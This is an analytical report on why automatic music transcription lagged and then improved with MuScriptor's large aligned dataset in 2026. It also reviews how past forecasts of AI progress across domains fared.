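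Of the 21 registered teams, eight submitted valid systems, two of which beat MT3. MIROS, from a team in Osnabrück, won with a multi-instrument F1 of 0.600. The best version of YourMT3+ scored 0.594, and MT3 scored 0.393. ByteDance's strong piano system, which had not been trained on most of the instruments, scored 0.172.

MIROS used a network first trained on large amounts of unlabelled music, which might be a way around the shortage of aligned recordings. It did worse than YourMT3+ on Slakh2100, a large synthesised dataset, but Chaturvedi and colleagues think YourMT3+ may have been fitted too closely to that dataset. The two systems' scores in the contest differed by 0.006, which is too little to show that training on unlabelled music gave MIROS an advantage.

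Accuracy fell steeply as the number of instruments increased. F1 fell by more than 0.28 for MIROS and 0.36 for the best version of YourMT3+ between pieces for one instrument and pieces for three. MIROS's precision fell from 0.91 to 0.46. The systems often detected instruments that were not playing, and they were poor at separating instruments of similar pitch or timbre. The size of the fall is uncertain because only six pieces were solos. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the fall was statistically significant for YourMT3+ and borderline for MIROS.

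Chaturvedi and colleagues give five reasons why transcription has progressed more slowly than other fields of AI. Each corresponds roughly to a type of bottleneck, but the field's history supports some better than others:

| Organisers' reason | Bottleneck | Evidence from the field's history |
|---|---|---|
| Too few large, open datasets | Data | Strong: piano and guitar improved when aligned recordings became available |
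| No commonly adopted benchmarks | Unclear standard of success | Mixed: piano researchers shared MAPS and MAESTRO, but those who worked on bands had no equivalent |
| Weak incentives for researchers | Effort | Plausible: only eight teams submitted valid systems |
| No common platform for comparing systems | Feedback to developers | Weak: MIREX had compared systems since 2005 |
| The complexity of musical sound | Method | Mixed: better methods helped, but a fixed difficulty cannot explain why piano improved so quickly |

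Since a program can check a system's notes only against a reference, the shortage of feedback for training is largely a shortage of data.

Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that data scarcity fundamentally limits performance. They note that nearly all the top systems trained on almost the same ten datasets, and that one version of YourMT3 with MT3's network and data, but more varied mixtures, scored only 0.395. But in their own results, the best version of YourMT3+ beat MT3 by 0.20 with largely the same data, so performance on these synthesised pieces must also have depended on method.

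### MulTTiPop and commercial recordings

In *MulTTiPop*, Pruyne, Stoler and colleagues (2026) tested MT3 and YourMT3+ on popular songs, which many people want to transcribe. They paired MIDI versions of the songs with the original recordings on YouTube, used a program to find the beats, and stretched the MIDI notes to match them. Annotators heard up to four possible alignments for each clip and accepted one for 49% of the clips. The finished dataset has 3.5 hours of music, in 572 clips from 374 songs dating from 1939 to 2009.

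These are the two systems' onset F1 scores:

| System | Instrument must match | Note need only be classed as pitched or percussive |
|---|---|---|
| MT3 | 10.9% | 27.8% |
| YourMT3+ | 11.5% | 28.7% |

Pruyne and colleagues first published higher figures. Song-Ze Yu told them about an error in the pitch tolerance, which had presumably let some wrong pitches count as correct, and they published new results.

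Mislabelled instruments explain part of the weakness. For example, YourMT3+ followed singing better than MT3 but labelled it as a saxophone, a label that seldom matched the reference. But even the lenient score is below 30%, so both systems must also have missed or invented many notes. MT3 tended to follow one or two parts at a time and drop the rest. YourMT3+ was more consistent but left out instruments and simplified rhythms.

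The reference is less exact than MAESTRO's, which probably lowers the scores somewhat. Pruyne and colleagues aligned each MIDI file with its recording only at the beats. At 120 beats a minute, the beats are 500 milliseconds apart, so playing a note a tenth of a beat late uses up the whole 50-millisecond tolerance. However, small timing errors cannot explain why the systems also failed to produce coherent transcriptions of dense music.

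Training data are a likely cause. A later version of MAESTRO had 199 hours of real solo piano recordings labelled with their exact notes. The closest dataset for pop bands, RWC-Pop, had 7 hours, all of songs composed for the dataset. Slakh2100 had 145 hours of pop with every instrument labelled, but the audio came from a synthesiser. It was the only multi-instrument pop dataset used to train either system, and Pruyne and colleagues suspect this is why both did badly on real recordings.

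### How accurately people transcribe

The claim that AI was far below skilled humans rested on expert judgement. In 2013, Benetos and colleagues wrote that even the latest systems were clearly worse than a human expert, but that people also make mistakes, need to listen several times and rely on what they know about music. The Centre for Digital Music (C4DM) at Queen Mary University of London made the same comparison in a 2015 tutorial and said that the gap was widest for music with several instruments. Neither source reports a score for human transcribers.

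Speech researchers could compare their systems with an estimated human error rate of about 4%. Without such a figure for music, a forecaster can't say what F1 would count as human-level. If two experts agreed on only 85% of the notes in a dense pop song, a system that scored 85% against either one's transcription might be as good as an expert. The 50-millisecond rule is also a poor test of people, who usually write down rhythms rather than clock times. It would be fairer to have musicians and systems transcribe the same clips into sheet music, then judge the pitch, rhythm and instrument of each note.

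### What a forecaster could have concluded in 2025

A single growth rate for "music transcription" would have misled a forecaster by averaging a nearly solved task with one that had barely begun to improve. Even for multi-instrument music, the rate depended on the test. Between MT3 in 2021 and YourMT3+ in 2024, scores rose by 20 points on the challenge pieces, or about 7 points a year, but by 0.6 points on commercial pop, or 0.2 a year. A system improving at the first rate would go from 60% to 80% in three years, while one improving at the second would take about 180 years to go from 11.5% to 50%.

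The flat bottom of the S-shaped curve explains only part of this difference. If we convert the scores to positions on a logistic curve, the improvement is still about 13 times as large on the challenge pieces as on pop songs. MulTTiPop did not exist in 2025, so a forecaster who relied on published scores might have expected steady progress. They could have found the problem by running both systems on a few familiar songs.

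Comparing instruments gave stronger evidence about the future. Piano transcription improved first through a better method and then through better data. Guitar transcription improved when Riley supplied aligned recordings for an existing design. Transcription of bands, like work on RNA, had modern methods but still lacked data, in this case real recordings with aligned notes.

But data should have been easier to obtain for bands than for RNA. Biologists have to determine each new RNA structure by experiment, whereas many recordings and transcriptions of popular music already existed and mainly needed to be matched. A forecaster in 2025 should therefore have given a high probability to a large improvement if a capable team assembled many hours of recordings aligned with transcriptions. Expecting 98% would have been less reasonable, because transcribing piano music doesn't involve identifying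 instruments, following singers or dealing with a producer's effects.

It was much less certain whether anyone would do this by a given date. The organisers of the 2025 challenge thought that researchers had little incentive to work on transcription, and most popular recordings are under copyright. Alignment was also laborious. Pruyne and colleagues started with 25,947 audio clips and MIDI files for 31,305 songs, but found only 1,164 likely matches and kept 572. A forecaster would have learned more about the timing by asking which groups were collecting aligned recordings, and how many hours they had, than by extrapolating from past scores.

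## Music transcription in 2026 and what caused the improvement

In July 2026, the AI developers Kyutai and Mirelo AI released MuScriptor, a system that transcribes several instruments at once in styles from classical to heavy metal. Rouard, Krause and colleagues (2026) report in *MuScriptor* that they trained it on more than 11,000 hours of real music with aligned notes, whereas MT3 had about 250 hours of real recordings, mostly of single instruments. MuScriptor scored more than twice as high as YourMT3+ on its developers' own test, but the gain was much smaller on most recordings from other sources.

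### How MuScriptor learned to transcribe

MuScriptor is a standard transformer with up to 1.3 billion parameters. It processes five seconds of audio at a time as a spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is at each moment. It also takes a list of the instruments in the whole track, but users can omit this because Rouard and colleagues left it out of a random 20% of training examples. Like MT3, MuScriptor outputs a sequence of note events, and it assigns each note to one of 36 instrument groups.

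In pre-training, the model learned from synthetic audio. A program picked excerpts from about 1.45 million MIDI files, changed each one's pitch, tempo, loudness and instruments, and played it through one of more than 250 sets of instrument sounds. The notes matched the audio exactly, and the program could turn each excerpt into an almost unlimited number of recordings.

Rouard and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 170,000 real recordings. For most of these, they had the audio and a separate list of notes, and had to align the two in time. If someone had already marked the bar lines in the audio, the researchers fitted the notes between those lines. Otherwise, a program stretched one version to fit the other by comparing their harmonies and note onsets, and rejected pairs that still matched badly. This automatic filtering probably let through more errors than the human checks that Pruyne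 and colleagues used for MulTTiPop, but the resulting dataset had about 3,000 times as much music.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on 300 tracks whose notes the developers had checked by hand. The model made eight different transcriptions of each five-second segment, and a program scored each one against the correct notes. The score was the sum of three F1 scores: one for onsets, one for onsets and offsets together, and one for the pitches sounding in each short slice of time.

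The program then subtracted the average of the eight scores from each score and divided by their standard deviation. If four transcriptions score 1.4 and four score 1.6, the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.1, so the results are −1 and +1. Training makes the transcriptions with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Four scores of 0.40 and four of 0.42 would also give −1 and +1, so the model can learn from a hard passage even when all its attempts are poor and nearly alike.

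Rouard and colleagues adapted this procedure from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method introduced to improve mathematical reasoning in language models. They say nobody had explored such training for music transcription before.

### What each stage added

Rouard and colleagues tested the model after each stage on 372 tracks. Their multi-instrument F1 is stricter than the 2025 challenge's because it counts a note as correct only if it has the right offset as well as the right pitch, onset and instrument, although drum hits don't need the right offset. The two sets of scores are therefore not comparable.

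| System | Onset F1 | Multi-instrument F1 |
|---|---|---|
| YourMT3+ | 32.5% | 21.9% |
| MuScriptor after synthetic audio | 26.1% | 15.2% |
| MuScriptor after real recordings | 52.5% | 41.7% |
| MuScriptor after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 48.2% |

After pre-training alone, MuScriptor was worse than YourMT3+. Training on real recordings then added 26.5 points to its multi-instrument F1, about 80% of the total rise from 15.2% to 48.2%.

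Fine-tuning on a small share of those recordings was enough for much of the gain. Rouard and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with different amounts of real data and measured F1 for onsets and offsets together, ignoring instruments. The pre-trained model scored 16.1% with no real data, 33.4% with 1% of the recordings (roughly 110 hours), and 42.3% with all of them, so the first 1% produced about two thirds of the improvement.

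That result depended on synthetic pre-training, since a model trained on the same 1% of the recordings without it scored only 9.9%. When Rouard and colleagues used all the recordings, pre-training raised the score only from 41.0% to 42.3%. A team with 110 hours of varied recordings and a large stock of MIDI files could probably have made much of this progress, so a forecaster did not need to expect anyone to collect 11,000 hours.

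Model size had a smaller effect. Among models trained only on real recordings, multi-instrument F1 was 35.2% with 60 million parameters and 40.5% with 1.3 billion. *Harmonica* (Ou, Martel and colleagues, 2026) lists YourMT3+ at 48.5 million parameters, so the smallest MuScriptor beat a system of similar size by 13 points on this test.

The 6.5 points from the last stage probably overstate what reinforcement learning contributed. The 300 tracks had more accurate notes than the rest of the training data, and Rouard and colleagues had chosen the test tracks for accuracy too. The model may have improved partly because it learned from cleaner examples. Rouard and colleagues don't report a comparison with a copy trained to imitate the same 300 tracks without reinforcement learning, which would have separated the two causes. The reward also consisted of measures that they used in the final test,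 so this stage trained the model directly to score well on them.

### Results on other recordings

The developers' test gave MuScriptor an advantage over YourMT3+ because the test tracks came from the same collection as MuScriptor's training recordings. Rouard and colleagues removed training tracks with similar titles, but the remaining ones could still share styles, sources and alignment methods with the test tracks. MuScriptor also received a list of the instruments in each track, although this seems to matter less. Without the list, the multi-instrument F1 of a version trained only on real recordings fell from 40.5% to 38.7%.

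Rouard and colleagues also compared the two systems on eight datasets that neither had used in training. The means in the last row are unweighted:

| Dataset | Multi-instrument F1, YourMT3+ | Multi-instrument F1, MuScriptor | Onset F1, YourMT3+ | Onset F1, MuScriptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach10 (chorales) | 26.4% | 34.7% | 59.8% | 43.1% |
| Dagstuhl ChoirSet (choral singing) | 2.6% | 11.5% | 22.3% | 14.4% |
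| PHENICX-Anechoic (orchestra) | 12.2% | 25.7% | 56.7% | 56.1% |
| RWC pop | 19.1% | 25.6% | 36.1% | 46.1% |
| RWC classical | 40.5% | 36.0% | 71.7% | 67.7% |
| RWC mixed genres | 17.2% | 23.7% | 36.9% | 44.7% |
| RWC jazz | 26.4% | 31.8% | 52.9% | 59.4% |
| RWC royalty-free music | 23.1% | 20.3% | 46.1% | 47.1% |
| Mean | 20.9% | 26.2% | 47.8% | 47.3% |

MuScriptor's average lead in multi-instrument F1 was about 5 points, compared with 26 on its developers' own test. It did worse than YourMT3+ on two datasets, and its average onset F1 was no better.

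MuScriptor was much better at identifying which pitches were sounding at a given moment, raising the average score from 58% to 70%. Rouard and colleagues attribute its lower onset scores to the difficulty of marking exactly when notes start in styles such as choral singing. But YourMT3+ was scored against the same reference notes and had better onset scores on four of the eight datasets. Automatic alignment may have left small timing errors in MuScriptor's training data, and the model may have learned to reproduce them. It would then often find the right note but place its start outside the 50-millisecond limit.

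An independent test found a much larger improvement on commercial pop. Xia, Zhang and Kong (2026), in *Randomized Scores and Diverse Timbres*, measured onset F1 without drums:

| Recordings | Instrument must match | YourMT3+ | MuScriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pop (MulTTiPop) | No | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| Commercial pop (MulTTiPop) | Yes | 12.4% | 28.3% |
| RWC, average of five collections | No | 48.4% | 51.9% |
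| RWC, average of five collections | Yes | 43.8% | 40.9% |
| Solo piano (MAPS) | No | 85.8% | 85.8% |

The result for pop may be somewhat too favourable. MulTTiPop's reference notes come from the Lakh MIDI collection, which MuScriptor also used in pre-training. MuScriptor's private collection of real recordings may also include some of the same songs. YourMT3+ had trained on synthesised versions of some Lakh files too, so the overlap affects both systems.

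Even with that uncertainty, past progress in music transcription would have been a poor guide. At the earlier rate of about 0.2 points a year, scores on MulTTiPop with matching instruments would have risen by less than half a point between YourMT3+ in 2024 and MuScriptor in 2026. Xia and colleagues measured a difference of about 16 points.

The same study provides further evidence that the real recordings were the main cause. Xia and colleagues trained their own transformer, with about 190 million parameters, on eight existing datasets. It reached only 23.3% on MulTTiPop with instruments ignored. Adding newly synthesised audio raised this to 24.0% at best, far below MuScriptor's 39.1%. They think the gap probably comes from MuScriptor's much larger collection of recordings.

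Synthetic audio was more useful for piano. Another experiment used the same musical excerpts but varied the number of piano sounds in training. The model's score on the real pianos in MAPS rose from 59.4% with 11 sounds to 75.7% with 285, and adding related keyboard instruments raised it to 78.1%. A model trained on real piano recordings scored 77.1%. Sufficiently varied synthetic sounds could therefore replace real recordings in training a model to transcribe an unfamiliar piano.

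Pop is harder to imitate because producers process the finished mix, and Xia and colleagues did not simulate that processing. Synthetic collections also differ from one another. *SPDMX* (2026) reports that a model trained on Slakh2100 scored a multi-instrument F1 of 1.0% on a different synthetic collection, while a model trained on that second collection reached 19.1%.

### Recordings of one instrument

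For single instruments, a network designed around musical sound can be more accurate than a general transformer many times its size. Ou and colleagues at the music software company BandLab developed a family of such networks called Harmonica. If a recording has energy at 220, 440 and 660 hertz, a single note at 220 hertz could account for all three as its fundamental and harmonics. Energy at 110 hertz as well would suggest that the 220-hertz sound is a harmonic of a lower note. Harmonica compares these related frequencies repeatedly as it processes the audio. Removing the comparisons lowered onset F1 from 88.9% to 82.2%.

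The largest Harmonica model, with 15.1 million parameters, scored 96.8% on MAESTRO and 90.9% on GuitarSet, while a MuScriptor model with 306 million parameters scored 76.6% and 80.8%. This comparison favors Harmonica, which had trained on other recordings from those datasets. MAPS is a better test because Ou and colleagues kept it out of Harmonica's training. On MAPS, Harmonica scored 87.4% and MuScriptor 80.6%. The best system in the comparison, HPPNet, scored 88.2% with 1.2 million parameters and a design specific to piano.

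None of these systems reached the 90.4% that a piano system had scored on MAPS by 2024. The large change in 2026 was in transcribing bands, and its size varied greatly between collections.

### From notes to sheet music

MuScriptor produces a list of notes, which another program has to convert into sheet music. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* how much can go wrong in this conversion. They tested all 24 combinations of eight systems that turn audio into notes and three programs that turn notes into a score, using 230 recordings of classical piano music. MuScriptor was not one of the eight systems.

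They compared each score with a published one by counting the symbols that someone would have to insert or delete to make them identical. The error is

100 × (insertions + deletions) ÷ (symbols in the output + symbols in the reference).

An error of 0 means an exact match. The best combination had an error of 86.6, so if its scores were as long as the reference scores, only about 13% of the symbols matched. Rubato, a newer system that converts piano audio directly to a score, had an error of 72.3, which means about 28% of the symbols matched under the same assumption. Some of the errors concern beams, slurs or other details that don't change the notes, and Wang and colleagues did not check whether musicians found the low-error scores easier to read. Even so, these results are very poor, given that note detection works better on piano than on any other instrument.

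A transcription may sound right when played back but be notated incorrectly. For example, if a pianist plays a note slightly late, a program can write the delay as a complicated rhythm, which reproduces the performance but isn't what the composer wrote. Wang and colleagues asked 106 people to listen to two computer performances of transcribed scores and choose the one closer to the original recording. The conversion program MuseScore tended to do best in playback, but a transformer trained for the task produced notation closer to the reference.

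Sebastian Murgul, who runs the transcription company Klangio, describes the same difficulty in an interview by Rothman (2026), *NAMM 2026*. He says software can easily measure exactly when a note starts, which people find hard, but has great difficulty working out the intended rhythm, which people find easy. He also says some systems with F1 scores above 99% do much worse in practical use. Klangio sells transcriptions as a first draft and expects people to correct what Murgul calls the last 5%. He gives no measurements for that figure and has a commercial interest in it being small.

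Some developers now train systems to produce readable music. *SheetSage2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on lead sheets, which contain a song's melody, chords, key and rhythm but not every instrument's part. A common error is to write one verse at 80 beats a minute and a similar verse at 160 because the drums enter and make the music seem faster. SheetSage2 chooses one reference tempo for the whole song before it places the notes. It beat the strongest earlier systems on 12 of 15 metrics.

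Jiang and colleagues also had too few labelled recordings, so they synthesised audio from about 361,000 MIDI files. A version of their model trained only on synthetic audio scored 57.8% on the vocal melodies of real pop songs, even though that audio contained no singing. What a model learns about pitch and rhythm can therefore transfer between very different sounds, at least for a single melody. Adding synthetic audio to real training data improved the average scores for beats, chords and song structure but made almost no difference for melody.

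Most systems that transcribe audio directly into scores work on excerpts of a few bars. *A Learned Musical-Time Coordinate for Piano Audio-to-Score Transcription* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored how to join such excerpts into a whole piece.

MuScriptor also cannot represent two notes of the same pitch on the same instrument at the same time, such as two violins playing in unison. Rouard and colleagues deleted the shorter of such notes from their test, and when they put them back, multi-instrument F1 fell from 48.2% to 42.0%. Other music does not fit ordinary notation. *Automatic Transcription of Microtonal Free-Rhythm Vocal Music* (2026) describes a program for Iranian classical singing, which uses pitches between the notes of a piano and has no regular beat. The program has transcribed 165 pieces, but experts still have to correct its output, and its developers have not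 yet measured its accuracy.

### General-purpose models

In August 2025, the musician Jeff Kaufman tested whether general models could write sheet music from a recording of a folk tune whose notation he already had. *Writing Out My Tunes* (jefftk, 2025) describes three methods, each tried with Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. He first uploaded the recording and asked for sheet music. He then tried converting the recording to MIDI with a specialised program, and finally converted that MIDI to a written music format and asked the models to tidy it up. None of the attempts succeeded. The closest was Claude's with the written format, which had most of the melody right but the rhythm badly wrong, even though the specialised program had already extracted the notes from the audio.

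No one appears to have published a repeat of this test with 2026 models. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (Carone, Ripollés and Roman, 2025) is a more systematic comparison from the same period. It tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen2.5-Omni on identifying chords, recognising melodies in a different key and judging syncopation, which is emphasis off the beat. The models were almost perfect when given the music as MIDI but less accurate when given audio. This agrees with the training experiments in which text improved a model's reasoning about sound but not its perception.

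Models struggle with music notation even when they don't need to listen. *OmniScore-Bench* (2026) tested recent models on copying printed music from an image into a text format. On melodies with one note at a time, OpenAI's Astra had a character error rate of 27.4% and Anthropic's Opus 45.4%. Astra scored nearly perfectly on FrontierMath Tier 4 but was clearly less accurate at reading a simple melody.

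General models seem better at comparing transcriptions than at making them. Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the same pairs as their human listeners, and its ranking of the 24 systems correlated with the listeners' ranking at 0.97. If such judgements were reliable for individual passages, developers could use them to train systems on recordings that have no aligned notes. That remains untested, and a ranking built from thousands of comparisons can be accurate even when many individual choices are wrong. Gemini also chose the first performance in a pair about 59% of the time, so Wang and colleagues had to present each pair in both orders.

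Another way to reuse a trained model is to have it process the audio for a transcription system. Rouard and colleagues tried this with MERT, which had learned from unlabelled music, and with Encodec, a network that compresses audio. A MuScriptor model with 300 million parameters reached a multi-instrument F1 of 39.7% with a plain spectrogram, 36.8% with MERT and 28.9% with Encodec. But MIROS won the 2025 challenge with a pretrained audio model, and SheetSage2 uses a later version of MERT. Pretrained representations may be more useful for chords and song structure than for exact notes. These models learned from audio, so their results are not evidence for or against transfer from mathematics.

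### The four premises applied to transcription

The result of the argument for carry-over depends on what we take the cause, C, to be. MuScriptor used reinforcement learning borrowed from AI work on mathematics, but it also used the broader approach behind language models of training a standard transformer on a very large amount of data.

| Premise | C is reinforcement learning with automatic scoring | C is a standard transformer trained on far more data |
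|---|---|---|
| C produced the gains in A | Probably a large part of those in mathematics | Yes, in language |
| People can apply C to music transcription | Yes, if they have correct notes to score against | Yes, if they can align enough recordings |
| Transcription was weak because it lacked C | Mostly false | Largely true for bands, false for solo piano |
| Someone will apply C | True by July 2026 | True by July 2026 |

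The analogy with mathematics fails at the third premise. MuScriptor scored 41.7% on its developers' test before any reinforcement learning, nearly twice YourMT3+'s score. Reinforcement learning also needed accurate reference notes, so it could not have removed the shortage of aligned recordings. Someone who predicted in 2025 that transcription would improve because reinforcement learning had worked in mathematics would have been right that it would improve, but mostly wrong about why.

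Transformers had been available to the field since 2021, so the missing part of the broader approach was data. It was probably scarce partly because too little effort had gone into producing it. The alignment methods that Rouard and colleagues used are similar to ones others had published by 2022, and many of the recordings and MIDI files must have existed for years. Rouard and colleagues mention that better transcription could help people build models that generate music, so progress in AI may have helped by making transcriptions more valuable as well as by supplying techniques.

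General models' progress on other tasks did not visibly contribute to the improvement in music transcription. MuScriptor learned transcription from its own training data, and the available tests of general models give little reason to think that their progress in mathematics had made them good at transcription.

The outcome also falls between the two short answers about slow domains. Transcription scores on commercial pop rose much faster than past progress would have suggested, but MuScriptor's F1 score for identifying both the note and the instrument was still below one third, far from the near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4. Even a forecaster who expected more aligned recordings to bring a large gain would have struggled to predict when it would come, because Kyutai and Mirelo built their collection privately and outsiders couldn't tell how many hours it contained.

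## The record of forecasts made across domains

Manifold's *Will human-level automated (AI or otherwise) music transcription exist in 2024?* let people bet play money on whether any system would match a trained human that year. Its creator, a self-described non-expert, applied the argument for carry-over. The creator thought music transcription resembled turning speech into text, which AI already did well, and so guessed that anyone who tried to build a music transcription model would have some success quickly. A trader replied that the task was probably within AI's reach, but that someone still had to build the system and there might be no profit in it.

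### How the market turned out

An AI system had to transcribe a song in djent, a rhythmically complex style of metal, about as well as a good musician could. The market's creator took this to mean well enough to record a cover with no noticeable difference in the notes. Before the creator settled the question, the market probability of success on Manifold was 26%.

The creator then tried three tools. The free version of Lamucal showed only chords. Klangio's transcription of a 30-second clip was barely recognisable. AnthemScore did better on the same clip but missed many notes visible in the spectrogram. The market resolved NO.

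The creator tested only one song with three free trials, which is weak evidence, and did not try research systems such as YourMT3+. Including them would probably not have changed the answer, given how badly YourMT3+ later did on commercial pop.

The argument failed mainly at its fourth premise, that someone would apply the cause in time. By the end of 2024, no one had released a system for bands trained on anything like the amount of data behind speech recognition. The creator was also partly wrong about why transcription was weak. The creator knew of nobody working on it, but researchers had been trying for decades and lacked aligned recordings most of all. The analogy with speech recognition left out the most important difference, which was that speech researchers had plenty of transcribed speech.

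The result does not refute the claim that a serious attempt would bring some success, and MuScriptor's higher scores on commercial pop in 2026 support it, though they are not evidence of human-level transcription. The price also depended on whether traders expected anyone to make a serious attempt in time, so it does not show what they thought of the technology.

### Two predictions about sheet music

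In 2025, the music teacher Ethan Hein reviewed Songscription, a web app that turns recordings into sheet music. In *AI transcription on MusicRadar*, he predicts that, in the longer term, accuracy will rise from 30% to 75% and then stop improving. One of his graduate students is convinced that within five years an app will turn an MP3 file into a well-formatted lead sheet.

Hein's doubts concern how software writes music down, not whether it can detect the notes. Songscription detected pitches and timing very accurately, but it misjudged time signatures and sometimes wrote every note a quaver late. He expects layout to be harder still, because someone has to decide what to leave out. When he asked his students to fit David Bowie's "Space Oddity" on one page, using any references they liked, they struggled, and the good solutions were all quite different. Hein therefore sees the bottleneck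 as largely the lack of a clear standard of success.

Neither prediction includes a way to measure accuracy. A page with every pitch right and every note a quaver late could score 100% for pitch and 0% for position in the bar. Comparing the app's page with a single reference would not work, because good lead sheets differ. In a fairer test, the app and professional musicians would write one-page lead sheets for unfamiliar songs chosen in advance, and session players would perform from them without knowing who had written which. The student would be right if the players did equally well with both in 2030.

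Hein's forecast of a plateau would take longer to confirm, because accuracy would have to reach about 75% and stay there for years while capable teams tried to raise it. A score of 90% would refute it immediately. Songscription's *Launch announcement* reports that the app can now write a separate part for each instrument, but this does not solve the problem of choosing what belongs on the page.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

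In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when a range of tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. The researchers' forecasts were therefore conditional on a laboratory trying, unlike those of the traders on Manifold.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, graded 32 of these milestones in February 2023. It counted only achievements that developers had made public, so it may have missed feasible tasks that nobody had attempted. The table groups its results by domain. A milestone appears in the third column if the median researcher gave it at least an even chance of being feasible within five and a half years.

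| Domain | Milestones | At least an even chance | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and question answering | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Programming and algorithms | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Images and video | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Speech and music | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Games | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 8 | 10 |

The researchers expected too much in games and robotics and too little in language and programming. Four of the eight likely milestones had not happened, all of them in games or robotics: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Six of the 24 less likely milestones had happened, none of them in games or robotics. AlphaGo's results came out in the same year as the survey, so a forecaster who expected the most progress where there had just been a breakthrough would have picked games, the wrong domain.

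The speech milestone was to transcribe a variety of accents as well as a typical person. The median researcher gave it a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Alexander graded the same milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly* and dated this one to 2022, four years before that 50% date. Rethink Priorities also judged that AI had achieved it, because OpenAI's Whisper system came close to professional transcribers. The survey's two music milestones were to compose a Top 40 song and a convincing imitation of Taylor Swift, and neither grader thought AI had managed them. The survey had no milestone for music transcription.

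Rethink Priorities summarised the forecasts with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. The researchers who made the forecasts scored 0.21. They would have done worse if the time to each of their predicted dates had been multiplied by 1.5 (0.26) or divided by 1.5 (0.29).

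The researchers had therefore judged the overall pace well, but the score is weak evidence that they knew which domains would advance first. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right figure. Half of the milestones they rated more likely happened, compared with a quarter of those they rated less likely. If the forecasts had contained no information about which milestones would come first, a split at least that favourable would still occur about 19% of the time. Rethink Priorities rounded most probabilities down to 10% or 50%, which may have hidden some of what the researchers knew.

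### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly different researchers. According to Alexander, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI system had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected that milestone in 2027.

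Researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. The correlation between the expected and actual dates was only about 0.1 to 0.2. In both surveys, Angry Birds was among the tasks they expected AI to master soonest, but AI still had not done so when Alexander wrote.

Alexander suspects that many researchers had no detailed model of progress and chose a number of years that sounded right for the task's difficulty. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone's expected date moved back by three years. It would have moved back by six if researchers had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept the same dates. People who forecast this way will look accurate when progress happens to match their usual numbers, as it did after 2016. They will also give similar dates to domains with very different bottlenecks.

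Researchers did change their forecasts for mathematics, which those in 2016 had considered one of the hardest domains on their list. The median date for AI to match top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for it to prove theorems fit for leading journals moved from 2066 to 2037. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026 several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Olympiad is a different contest from the Putnam, but the result makes 2051 look far too late.

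### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions. MATH consists of competition problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth benchmark measures adversarial robustness, the ability to classify images correctly after someone has altered them slightly in order to fool the system. These were the forecasts and results for 30 June 2022:

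| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial robustness (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Of the four results, only robustness was lower than forecast. Robustness and video recognition were within the forecasters' 90% intervals, while MATH and MMLU were outside them. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more would have been outside only about 5% of the time.

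Progress on MATH was fast even though scores started low. The record was 6.9% when the contest began, and the benchmark's creators had warned that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew and that, if the trend continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms. Steinhardt was surprised that forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, later made a separate forecast for 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

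However, the size of the MATH error depended on the timing of one result. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) explains that a system called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. Its developers published the result on the day the forecasts closed. If the forecasts had closed a day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high, so a single deadline is a poor test when progress comes in jumps.

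In the second year, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU, which were much more accurate. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He had listed specific sources of improvement and estimated how much each would add, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. He correctly expected MMLU to rise through general improvements in language models and MATH to need more targeted work.

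Hypermind's forecast for MATH was also reasonable that year, but the MMLU result was again far above the range Hypermind had forecast. Steinhardt reviewed only those two benchmarks, so his review cannot show whether forecasters kept overestimating robustness.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

A later survey found no consistent tendency to underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions by 421 people for the end of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid AI progress.

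| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (before Tier 4 existed) | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 1 is the level of human experts.)

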